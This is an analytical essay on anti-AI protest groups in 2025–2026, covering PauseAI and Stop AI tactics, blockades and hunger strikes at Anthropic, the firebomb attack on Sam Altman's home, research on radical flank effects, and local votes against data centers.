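Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. PauseAI wants a pause, after which development might resume under proper controls, whereas Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI). An appeal reproduced in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* called on the US government to shut down OpenAI and every other company trying to build AGI.

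Stop AI is best known for blocking entrances. In February 2025, members who already faced charges over earlier protests chained the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. Kirchner told the crowd that they would "put our bodies on the line", as quoted in KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade can't have delayed much work. Police arrested three people, including Reichstadter. Later that year, someone from San Francisco's public defender's office climbed onto a stage where Sam Altman was speaking and handed him a subpoena to appear at the protesters' trial, giving Stop AI a chance to put its case to him in court.

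UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares this approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British environmental groups that courted arrest. Stop AI argues on its website that non-violent movements can succeed quickly "when a large enough group of people cooperate towards a common goal", but it has not had a large group itself.

Stop AI has been as hostile to the AI safety camp as to AI companies. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, who chaired the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, a murderer. Another shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, who has spent years warning about AI. Émile Torres, co-author of the TESCREAL thesis, has been one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters and appeared on the first episode of its podcast. Torres considers the effective altruists' ideas about extinction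 dangerous, but a shared dislike of the AI safety establishment was evidently enough for Torres to ally with Stop AI.

In November 2025, Stop AI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group feared that he might attack OpenAI's staff and warned the authorities and AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Stop AI and Torres denounced the man. PauseAI US said that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded, though Transformer notes that PauseAI had organised a protest with the same man in 2024.

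| Group | Demand | Main tactics | Turnout | Rules on law and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (international) | Temporary pause, through an international treaty | Legal marches, meetings with politicians | 2 at the first British protest; about 1,000 in London in November 2026 | No violence; members may not break the law |
| PauseAI US | The same | Meetings with congressional staff, legal protests | Usually small | No violence; members must follow the law |
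| Stop AI | Permanent ban on artificial general intelligence | Blockades, disruption of events, hunger strikes | Took part in a protest of more than 100 at Anthropic in November 2026 | No violence; members may break the law |
| ControlAI | Binding limits on the most dangerous AI | Lobbying, advertising | Holds no demonstrations | Works through official channels |
| Pull The Plug | Regulation and democratic control of AI | Marches, public assemblies | Hundreds in London in December 2026, with Extinction Rebellion | No violence |

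Reliable figures for membership and money are scarce. PauseAI was short of funds in 2026 and appealed for donations. Its organisers put ControlAI's budget at roughly ten times their own. Volunteers do much of PauseAI's work, and the comparison of gun control and gun rights groups suggests that this will make it hard for PauseAI to keep its supporters once AI is less in the news.

### The protests of 2026

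On 21 March 2026 a new group called Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history, according to Futurism, though earlier protests had been small. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, counted dozens of people, and Transformer put the crowd between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly men and nearly all white. But the speakers included Elmore and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, which had for decades treated persuading the public as a distraction.

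Three weeks later a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and PauseAI, whose online forum the suspect had used, condemned the attack.

Protest crowds grew in the autumn. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". News of AI agents hacking companies appeared at about the same time. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Miller told him that after three years of steady growth "suddenly the message clicks". Coxon's resignation had done more for recruitment than any protest, even though the group had given up on seeking change from the inside.

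Far fewer people marched than signed up, which takes only a minute. On 21 November about 1,000 people joined PauseAI in central London and walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, gave nearly the same number as the British coverage and described most of the marchers as young. Both counts may come from the organisers, who considered the march their largest rally so far.

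Two days before the London march, Anthropic's shares began trading after the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. More than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters that day. Around noon, dozens of them sat or stood in the doorway and ignored private security guards' requests to leave. Police began making arrests at about half past two. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, saw at least four people in handcuffs, including Reichstadter. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) also reports around four arrests. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would receive tickets and court dates and be released, but the department would not confirm the number of arrests.

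The San Francisco crowd wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor. Coxon and the AI professor David Krueger attended, and Krueger spoke. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, one of the people blocking the door, called the building "a crime scene", according to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026).

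Police in New York also arrested at least four people that day, after protesters rushed to block the front door of the Nasdaq stock exchange's Times Square building, according to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026). These protesters came from groups such as Stop Funding Billionaires, Climate Defiance and the city's democratic socialists, according to *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026). They worried mainly that Anthropic would fail and that an AI bubble would burst, taking teachers' and firefighters' pensions with it, whereas most of the San Francisco protesters worried that Anthropic would succeed. The New York protesters also objected to the American military's use of Anthropic's models.

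### Hunger strikes and the December march

A few days after the blockade, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) reports that 2 December was his tenth day, though other coverage implies a slightly later start. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender published eight conditions and promised to eat if any one of them was met. Anthropic could meet one on its own by publishing a warning that AI might kill everyone.

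He was following an example from September 2025, when Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days and Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi stopped after about a week because he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to stop. Trazzi had once attended a short PauseAI protest and concluded that nobody could pressure a company in a single day. He told Transformer that pressure comes from "coming every day" and "actually being annoying".

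A hunger strike can work by forcing its target to give in or by drawing public attention. Companies competing over such valuable technology were unlikely to stop because three people were fasting, so any effect had to come through publicity. Callender's conditions are better designed for this. Anthropic could end the strike without giving up much, and if it refuses, he can ask why it will not tell the public what it tells investors. In its filings for the share sale, the company warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

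Pho observes that AI safety advocates describe the danger as urgent, yet few of them will take drastic measures. A person can believe that AI may kill everyone and still think that chaining a door shut will make no difference or will make the cause look ridiculous, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy. PauseAI prohibits illegal action partly for reasons like these.

Companies have visibly responded to direct action mostly with security measures, such as posting guards, calling the police and locking buildings. None of the protests had brought about a pause by early December 2026. If they have influenced the companies, they have probably done so indirectly, through politicians, journalists and employees.

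On 5 December a march in London took much the same route as PauseAI's, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. In *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, an article on a small news site, Mills (2026) put attendance in the hundreds and reported that police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. Extinction Rebellion helped to organise the march, but Pull The Plug, a newer group, described itself as leading it. Pull The Plug says ordinary people set it up out of concern for their industries, their communities and the environment. Its complaints include stolen copyright, surveillance, misinformation, data centers and harm to women, racialised people and trans people, but not extinction, though some placards at the march read "Stop AI before it stops us".

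### The argument over a mass movement

In 2026, PauseAI set out its case for a mass movement. It argued that a binding international pause would cost a powerful industry a great deal of money and constrain governments that want their own country to lead in AI, so even sympathetic politicians have little reason to push for one unless voters demand it. Companies organise easily because each has so much at stake, but the public has to be organised deliberately because its interest is spread across millions of people who each gain little by acting alone. PauseAI's leaders add that a policy won by persuading one president can disappear under the next, while an organised public is harder to get rid of.

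Supporters of a movement also point to SB 1047, a fairly modest 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans and audits for the largest models. Much of the industry opposed it, and the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. If companies fight moderate proposals as hard as ambitious ones, there is much less reason to propose moderate ones. One bill is weak evidence that companies do this, but it changed the minds of some people who had considered a pause politically impossible.

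The researcher Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement would be a mistake. He considers AI safety's best assets to be its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulation. In an Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 72 per cent of British respondents said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. Leicht fears that a badly run movement would waste both assets by tying serious organisations to what he called "perceived crackpot protesters". He also expects a movement to take up popular causes, such as child safety and bans on data centers, until existential risk drops out of the resulting laws. In a September 2025 essay he predicted that the movement would be "captured by reductive overtones" and muddy the policy debate.

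Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, gave Transformer the example of data centers' water use. Many opponents of AI consider it a scandal, while many AI safety researchers think claims about it are exaggerated. A coalition would have to decide whether to repeat those claims.

Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, called Leicht's attitude a form of "anti-politics". McCoy argues that Congress will pass some kind of AI legislation and that the people who take part will decide what it contains. He told Transformer that the people AI is already hurting will fight hardest, and that their worries don't mean they "don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He sees lost jobs, surveillance, data centers and existential risk as results of the same problem, the power of unaccountable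 billionaires.

Both sides can use a 2025 survey by Seismic, which found that existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. McCoy's allies take this to mean that the issue cannot get into legislation without help from more popular ones, while Leicht would presumably take it as evidence that a coalition would drop existential risk first.

PauseAI's experience gives Leicht's worry some support, though the problem can be resisted. One of the group's Australian founders estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. Australian volunteers bring conversations with politicians back to extinction, but a PauseAI speaker at a joint march in London in February 2026 apparently did not mention it at all.

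The November marches fit McCoy's argument less well. In the spring he had said that talk of extinction was "not the message that is going to get hundreds of people" to a protest. PauseAI then drew about 1,000 people with a demand about the most advanced AI, and two weeks later a march with a much broader list of complaints drew hundreds over nearly the same route. Two rough counts can't settle the question, and PauseAI had the advantage of the September news, but the counts don't suggest that a campaign has to play down extinction to draw a large crowd.

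A more worrying version of Leicht's objection is that a movement creates political pressure that others can redirect, and AI companies have far more experienced lobbyists than PauseAI has. They might accept a treaty, obtain an exemption for "safety research" and keep working under it while their smaller rivals had to stop. PauseAI's organisers reply that they can guard against this by making a precise demand, so that supporters would notice if someone changed it, and by training members to recognise sham self-regulation. A precise demand would help, but politicians also need to know who can accept a deal on the movement's behalf, and nobody can while two PauseAI groups, Stop AI and Pull The Plug are all protesting.

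Leicht is more persuasive about the content of future laws than about credibility. Biden's executive order was revoked despite expert credibility, and scientists can stay credible while other people march. Miller's favourite precedent is the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined popular pressure with work inside Parliament. That campaign took 20 years to end the trade and about three more decades to abolish slavery fully, so people who expect superhuman AI within a few years can take only limited reassurance from it.

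### The statement against Anthropic

The dispute over trying to influence AI companies from within is sharpest over Anthropic. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US complained that some people in AI safety still divide the leading companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all are in the same race. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company". The same nonprofit had organised the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Dario Amodei signed.

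The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cite the company's February 2026 decision to drop its promises to pause even if its competitors did not. Both safety researchers and accelerationists signed the statement.

Accelerationists could sign because the statement judges a company's conduct without requiring signatories to believe that AI is likely to kill people. Many of them had long suspected that Anthropic's warnings were a way of getting regulation that would burden its rivals. Anthropic's money also supports much of the AI safety camp's election spending, so damage to its reputation weakens an opponent. Both accelerationists and safety researchers could agree that Anthropic does not practise what it preaches, but the safety researchers want it to stop what it is doing, while the accelerationists want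 it to drop the warnings.

The safety researchers took a risk by accepting such allies. If readers decide that even the most safety-minded company is insincere, some will support binding rules for all companies, but others will conclude the danger was never real.

Anthropic has argued since its early years that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, and that it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. From there they can study the most capable models, show that safeguards are compatible with commercial success and influence regulation. On this reasoning, a unilateral pause would hand the lead to a less careful developer. The company says on its website that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

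Part of this defence is sound. Researchers need access to advanced models to find out how they misbehave, and one company's withdrawal would not end the race. But the defence leaves out Anthropic's own contribution to the race, since the company's models and fundraising also push its competitors to hurry. The same reasoning could justify almost any step as long as a less scrupulous rival exists. Protesters take the risk warnings in Anthropic's share filings as a confession, but the warnings are weak evidence because companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose everything that might go badly wrong.

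Trazzi's demand in March addressed Anthropic's reasoning more directly than most of the protesters' slogans did. He asked each chief executive to promise publicly to pause if all the others did. A company that would rather everyone stopped, but fears stopping alone, gives up nothing by making that promise, because it takes effect only when its rivals stop too. The company therefore can't easily cite competitors as its reason for refusing. The promise would still need a definition of "pause", inspectors who could check what happens inside data centers, and the agreement of Chinese developers. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the safety nonprofit Palisade Research, wanted governments to act rather than wait for companies to agree. In The San Francisco Focal's report on the November blockade, he argued that governments should forbid companies to develop technology that the companies themselves say will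 endanger everyone's lives.

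## The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's house and the effects of radical wings

The protesters who blocked doors and fasted outside AI companies put only themselves at risk. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The fire burned the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Groups that had been arguing over whether to block doorways now had to explain what connection, if any, they had to the attack.

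### Allegations and findings

Most of the public information about the suspect comes from prosecutors. In *Criminal Complaint* (2026), FBI agent Villalobos swore three days after the attack that cameras had recorded Moreno-Gama at both Altman's house and OpenAI's headquarters. Guards said he had threatened to burn down the headquarters and kill anyone inside. According to the agent, he was carrying a document he had apparently written, which said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, named other AI executives and investors, and discussed "our impending extinction". *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) adds that Moreno-Gama asked others to join his movement. These are all allegations, and the agent had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than a jury needs to convict.

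Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges and eight state charges, the latter including two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that Judge Kenneth Wine then refused to release him before trial, finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public. On 8 July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that hearing, prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

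The lawyers disagree most about the defendant's state of mind. His public defender says he has a history of autism, started seeing a psychiatrist in February and was in acute psychosis during the attack. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accuses prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder". District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said in the spring that there was no evidence of mental illness. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home appears* quotes her as seeing "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". Her statement looks weaker since the July hearing, where the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not asking for that yet. Serious illness would not rule out a political motive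 for choosing the target.

It is also unclear whether Moreno-Gama had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf, as a possible co-conspirator. Two days after the fire, police arrested two other people over gunfire near the house (The Next Web, *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack*, 2026). *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as a second attack on the house, but the authorities had attributed only the first to hatred of AI. Transformer reports that police released the pair while continuing to investigate, and that neither had any known connection to Moreno-Gama. The gunfire is therefore poor evidence of a wave of violence against AI companies.

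His known links to organised groups are slight. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous". He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and wrote about extinction on Substack. His lawyer told reporters that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI (Newsday, 2026). He evidently knew the AI safety camp's arguments and had spent time among people who discussed lawful ways to act on them. No public evidence so far suggests that any of them encouraged him to attack anyone.

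### Where people drew the line

PauseAI condemned the attack and objected to commentators who had called the suspect, Moreno-Gama, a "PauseAI activist". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Stop AI also condemned it and that both groups said he had never been a member. Membership is a fair test of affiliation, since anyone can join a public chat server. The two groups had not been on the same side in November 2025, when Stop AI warned that a man from its own ranks might be dangerous and PauseAI US then described him as "associated with the organization StopAI". *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces Stop AI's message to the man, which said he had not yet "crossed a line you can't come back from". Stop AI disowned his actions but could not deny that he had belonged to it.

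In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "utterly indefensible" and said that violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI. He was judging people by their methods, so on his view everyone who argues peacefully belongs in the conversation, including OpenAI. The headline of Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) instead called the suspect an "AI doomer", which classifies him by his beliefs. That label puts him in the same group as Geoffrey Hinton and every pacifist who fears extinction, so campaigners had good reason to dislike it.

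Some members of the public were delighted. Transformer found Instagram users, many posting under their full names, asking where they could contribute to a bail fund. It compared them to the people who made a folk hero of Luigi Mangione after the killing of a health insurance executive in December 2024. The technology journalist Brian Merchant thought the attack appealed to people because they saw AI billionaires as almost unaccountable. These commenters saw a conflict between ordinary people and the very rich, and hardly cared whether the suspect feared extinction or objected to higher electricity bills. A reporter's selection of comments can't show how common this attitude was, but it shows that approval came mostly from outside the camp whose arguments the suspect had adopted.

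After the attack on Altman's house, the FBI's acting head in San Francisco promised to protect "our nation's innovation leaders". The U.S. attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to coerce the government or change policy. The defence wants the suspect seen as a patient rather than a political actor.

Within hours, Altman posted a photograph of his family and asked people to tone down their rhetoric about AI. This shifted part of the responsibility from the attacker to the industry's critics, most of whom had never suggested hurting anyone. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) also blamed apocalyptic language but pointed out that executives use it themselves. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, quoted Altman's Senate testimony that the technology could "go quite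 wrong", along with warnings from Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Anthropic. Experts interviewed for *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) said enthusiasts, including accelerationists, share some of the responsibility with the "doomers", because telling people that AI is disruptive and can't be stopped can make them desperate.

Before the attack, the Center for AI Safety had already parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, because clips had surfaced in which he called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down. His departure is better evidence that the center meant to keep such language out than a press statement condemning violence after it has happened, which is easy for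 an organisation to issue.

### The radical flank effect

Sociologists were studying how a movement's radicals affect its moderates long before anyone protested against AI. They usually follow Herbert Haines, who distinguished two radical flank effects in 1984. The effect is negative when radicals discredit the whole movement and turn people against moderates who had nothing to do with them. It is positive when radicals make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or create a crisis that the authorities can end by making a deal with the moderates.

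Haines tested this on the American civil rights movement by tracing the money its main organisations received from outside supporters between 1957 and 1970. Outside income for moderate organisations grew sharply as the movement's radical wing became more prominent, although many people had assumed that riots and Black militancy would frighten donors away. Organisations that became radical themselves, such as the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, lost support. Haines concluded that the positive effect had outweighed the negative one, at least among donors.

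Data on donors in one country can't establish why they gave, so later researchers ran experiments. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two, one on animal rights and a preregistered one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied whether another group in the same movement had a radical agenda and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property. When the other group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose modestly, because it seemed less radical by contrast and participants identified with it more. A radical agenda alone did not increase support.

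Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in a study published in 2024. They surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil, a group that demanded an end to new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and milder environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. It rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Surveying the same people both times is a strength, but the study had no unexposed comparison group because the whole country saw the news. The change was also small, and greater support for an environmental charity does not necessarily mean greater willingness to accept higher fuel prices.

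Violent protest has a worse record with voters. In a 2020 study of Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972, Omar Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties near nonviolent protests. The effect of violent protests was harder to measure, because places that had them already differed from places that did not. Wasow therefore compared places by how much rain fell after the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, since rain kept people indoors. Assuming that April rain could influence November votes only through the protests, he estimated that violent protests moved somewhere between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election. A likely reason is that when protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked less about rights and more about controlling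 crime and disorder.

Haines and Wasow reached opposite conclusions about the same country in much the same years, but both can be right because they measured different audiences. Worry about riots could lead foundations to fund moderates as an alternative and white voters to choose candidates who promised order. Violence also affects who is willing to join a movement. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 nonviolent campaigns to topple governments or end occupations, and found in 2015 that armed groups alongside them had no consistent direct effect on success. However, campaigns with such groups tended to have lower participation, which made success less likely.

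### An attacker whom no group claims

None of these studies covers an attack by one person on another person's home. The Just Stop Oil campaign was disruptive but nonviolent, and the violence in Wasow's study was collective. Simpson and colleagues included violent tactics, but they told participants that a group within the movement was using them. A lone attacker has no spokesman, makes no offer that the authorities could accept and can't promise to stop, so the bargaining version of the positive effect doesn't apply.

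The contrast version depends on people distinguishing the radical group from the moderate one. British adults already knew Friends of the Earth and could tell it from Just Stop Oil. Far fewer Americans could have told PauseAI from Stop AI in April 2026, and Fortune published an article explaining the difference only after the attack. Someone who first hears of PauseAI because a suspected firebomber used its chat server has no earlier impression of the group to weigh against that news. The negative effect seems more likely in such cases, so the quick, specific denials were sensible.

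Wasow's mechanism probably applies best here. For some days the news was much more about Altman's safety and his critics' tone than about whether OpenAI's products were dangerous. But lasting damage is hard to find. PauseAI UK's surge of sign-ups that September might have been larger without the attack, but people were clearly still willing to sign up. One attack that injured nobody may have been too small to change many people's opinions for long, and a death could have a very different effect.

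The attack gave people at AI companies and their allies who already disliked the AI safety camp another reason to dislike it. It also made the suspect briefly popular among critics of billionaires, though it didn't necessarily make anyone more interested in alignment research or a treaty. An average effect on "the public" would hide both reactions. The AI safety camp's most important audiences are legislators and potential volunteers, and the evidence from the 1960s and from Chenoweth and Schock suggests that violence is more likely to put both off than to win them over.

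### Whether warnings of extinction lead to violence

Abrams argues that people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk and become more willing to support extreme acts. In an apocalypse, ordinary moral rules can seem not to apply. She cites the Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who sent bombs for nearly 20 years because he thought industrial technology was ruining humanity. Her closest precedent is the Zizians, a cult-like group on the fringe of the rationalist community that investigators have linked to six deaths. Its leader had come to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence.

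These examples show that apocalyptic belief and violence can go together, but not how often, because Abrams chose cases in which violence had occurred. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and almost none of them attacked anybody. The AI examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. Kaczynski objected to industrial society as a whole, long before most people had heard of AI risk, and the dead in the Zizian cases include a landlord and a border patrol agent but no AI executives.

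Moreno-Gama's case fits her argument better. Before the attack, he told the makers of the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race", and prosecutors say his document gave the same reason. That belief might lead to violence through a crude calculation of consequences, in which one death seems justified if it could save everybody. The calculation is wrong even if only consequences matter, because OpenAI would appoint another chief executive, its rivals would carry on and governments would have a reason to treat campaigners as a threat. Someone in a psychotic crisis may not think through these consequences.

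Transformer responds to such worries by pointing to the climate movement. Campaigners have told the public for decades that climate change threatens civilisation, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. Some groups in the wider environmental movement did commit arson, notably the Earth Liberation Front, which burned buildings in the United States around the turn of the century but killed nobody. This is good evidence that warnings of existential danger seldom lead people to kill.

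It is less reassuring about AI in particular. Climate change builds up over decades and comes from billions of people burning fuel, so killing one executive would achieve nothing. Some AI campaigners expect everyone to die within years because of a few companies with well-known leaders. American opponents of abortion may be a closer comparison, since many of them believe that mass murder is taking place and can name a local doctor they hold responsible. Nearly all of them have been peaceful, but the National Abortion Federation has counted 11 murders in attacks on providers since 1977. If AI campaigners had a similar record, any one of them would be very unlikely to turn violent, but a small number of well-known people would be at real risk.

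Warnings of extinction therefore probably raise the risk of violence a little, mainly among people who are already unwell or isolated. That is not a good reason to stop making them if the danger is real, and Abrams herself wants companies to be open about risks. Her advice to rely on "facts and not fear" doesn't help much, because the camps disagree about whether extinction is a realistic prospect. Looking at what speakers add to the warning would be more useful. A Stop AI protester called a speaker at an effective altruism conference a murderer, but a campaigner can say that a technology may kill everyone without accusing its developers of murder. In a 2023 article in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that governments enforce a ban on dangerous AI, if necessary by bombing an illegal data center. His proposal was about states and treaties, but a desperate reader could miss the distinction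 between state enforcement and private violence.

The warnings can also make people desperate when combined with the talk of inevitability that worried the experts in Combs's article. People who fear a catastrophe have a reason to vote, march or write to a legislator as long as they think those things might work. An executive who says that AI could end humanity and that nobody can stop it leaves them without hope or a peaceful option. Transformer similarly argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do than attack someone. The climate record is consistent with this, but access to a peaceful group does not seem to have been enough for Moreno-Gama, who had found PauseAI's server about two years before the attack.

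## Data center opponents and the populist coalition

In 2026, campaigns against data centers planned near people's homes removed local politicians from office and won dozens of local votes. These campaigns involved far more people than the protests outside AI companies, and few of them began with a fear of extinction. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the voters' concerns as electricity costs, local control and the speed of the construction boom. Black environmental organisers had already fought such projects for years, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

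A data center is easier to oppose than a future AI system because it has a specific location and needs permits from officials who are accountable to voters.

### How Piqua turned on its commissioners

Piqua, a city of 20,000 people in western Ohio, went from approving a data center to banning them within a year. In November 2025 its city commission fast-tracked a project of about 600 acres with an emergency resolution and approved a tax abatement for it, according to Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback*. The developer was an unfamiliar company called J5 LLC. The city had signed a nondisclosure agreement that stopped officials from saying who owned it, so residents knew about the tax break but not who would benefit.

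An online petition, *Save Piqua! Stop the data center*, said its supporters were "not against progress" but would not sacrifice "our water, tranquility, and financial stability". It had more than 2,500 signatures by April 2026. That month, Hunterbrook traced a corporate filing in Nevada to a building at Meta's headquarters. Opponents protested in June. The group Save Piqua told WHIO, a local television station, that the city had not adequately heard residents before approving the project.

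Meta's role became official in August. According to WHIO's *Meta revealed as company behind proposed Piqua data center* (2026), the company pledged $8 million for emergency services and promised to invest $1 billion in the area if the project went ahead. But some residents wanted a recall, a vote to remove the commissioners before their terms ended. The City of Piqua's charter requires a recall petition to gather signatures from 1,250 voters, about one for every sixteen residents, within thirty days. Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026) reports that on 3 November voters removed the mayor and two other commissioners who had backed the project. They also banned data centers from the city. WHIO's *Changes coming to Piqua after elections* (2026) mentions another city election in February.

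Secrecy made the organisers' work much easier, because people who disagreed about how much water the project would use could still agree that they should have known who was coming. It also gave Piqua's voters a grievance against the commissioners who had kept the secret, whom they could remove from office, unlike Meta's executives. Months before the recall, an Ohio legislator had proposed banning nondisclosure agreements for elected leaders of villages, townships and counties. As Hunterbrook describes it, the ban would not cover a city like Piqua.

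A ban does not necessarily stop a project that already has permission. In Trenton, a smaller city in the same state, the company Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data center on former farmland when residents petitioned to ban data centers. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* reports that the city council refused to put the ban on the ballot, although the petition had 336 valid signatures. The state Supreme Court overruled the council, and the ban passed with 80 per cent of the vote.

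Prologis then sued in federal court, arguing that the ban is unconstitutional and can't apply to a project with permits. *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban* (Nissley, 2026) reports that lawyers for local taxpayers disagree. Construction was continuing in mid-November. In July, *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (WYSU, 2026) reported that Barry Blankenship, one of the petition's leaders, thought the amendment could prevent only future data centers.

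### The November 2026 ballots

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 of the results went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) gives a breakdown from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, that includes five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums in Maine and two votes in Illinois that only expressed opposition. Other places tightened their zoning or gave voters a veto over large projects. The categories are loose, since *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five outright bans in Ohio alone and others in California and Florida. Redbud Consulting, which tracked the votes separately, counted 45 measures but also found only one that favoured the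 industry.

That one was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where residents voted 325 to 105 against requiring independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. The vote was not a clear endorsement of data centers. The proposal would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there, and Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, argued that the rules would have burdened other businesses and cost too much for such a small town. The measure's supporters blamed a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

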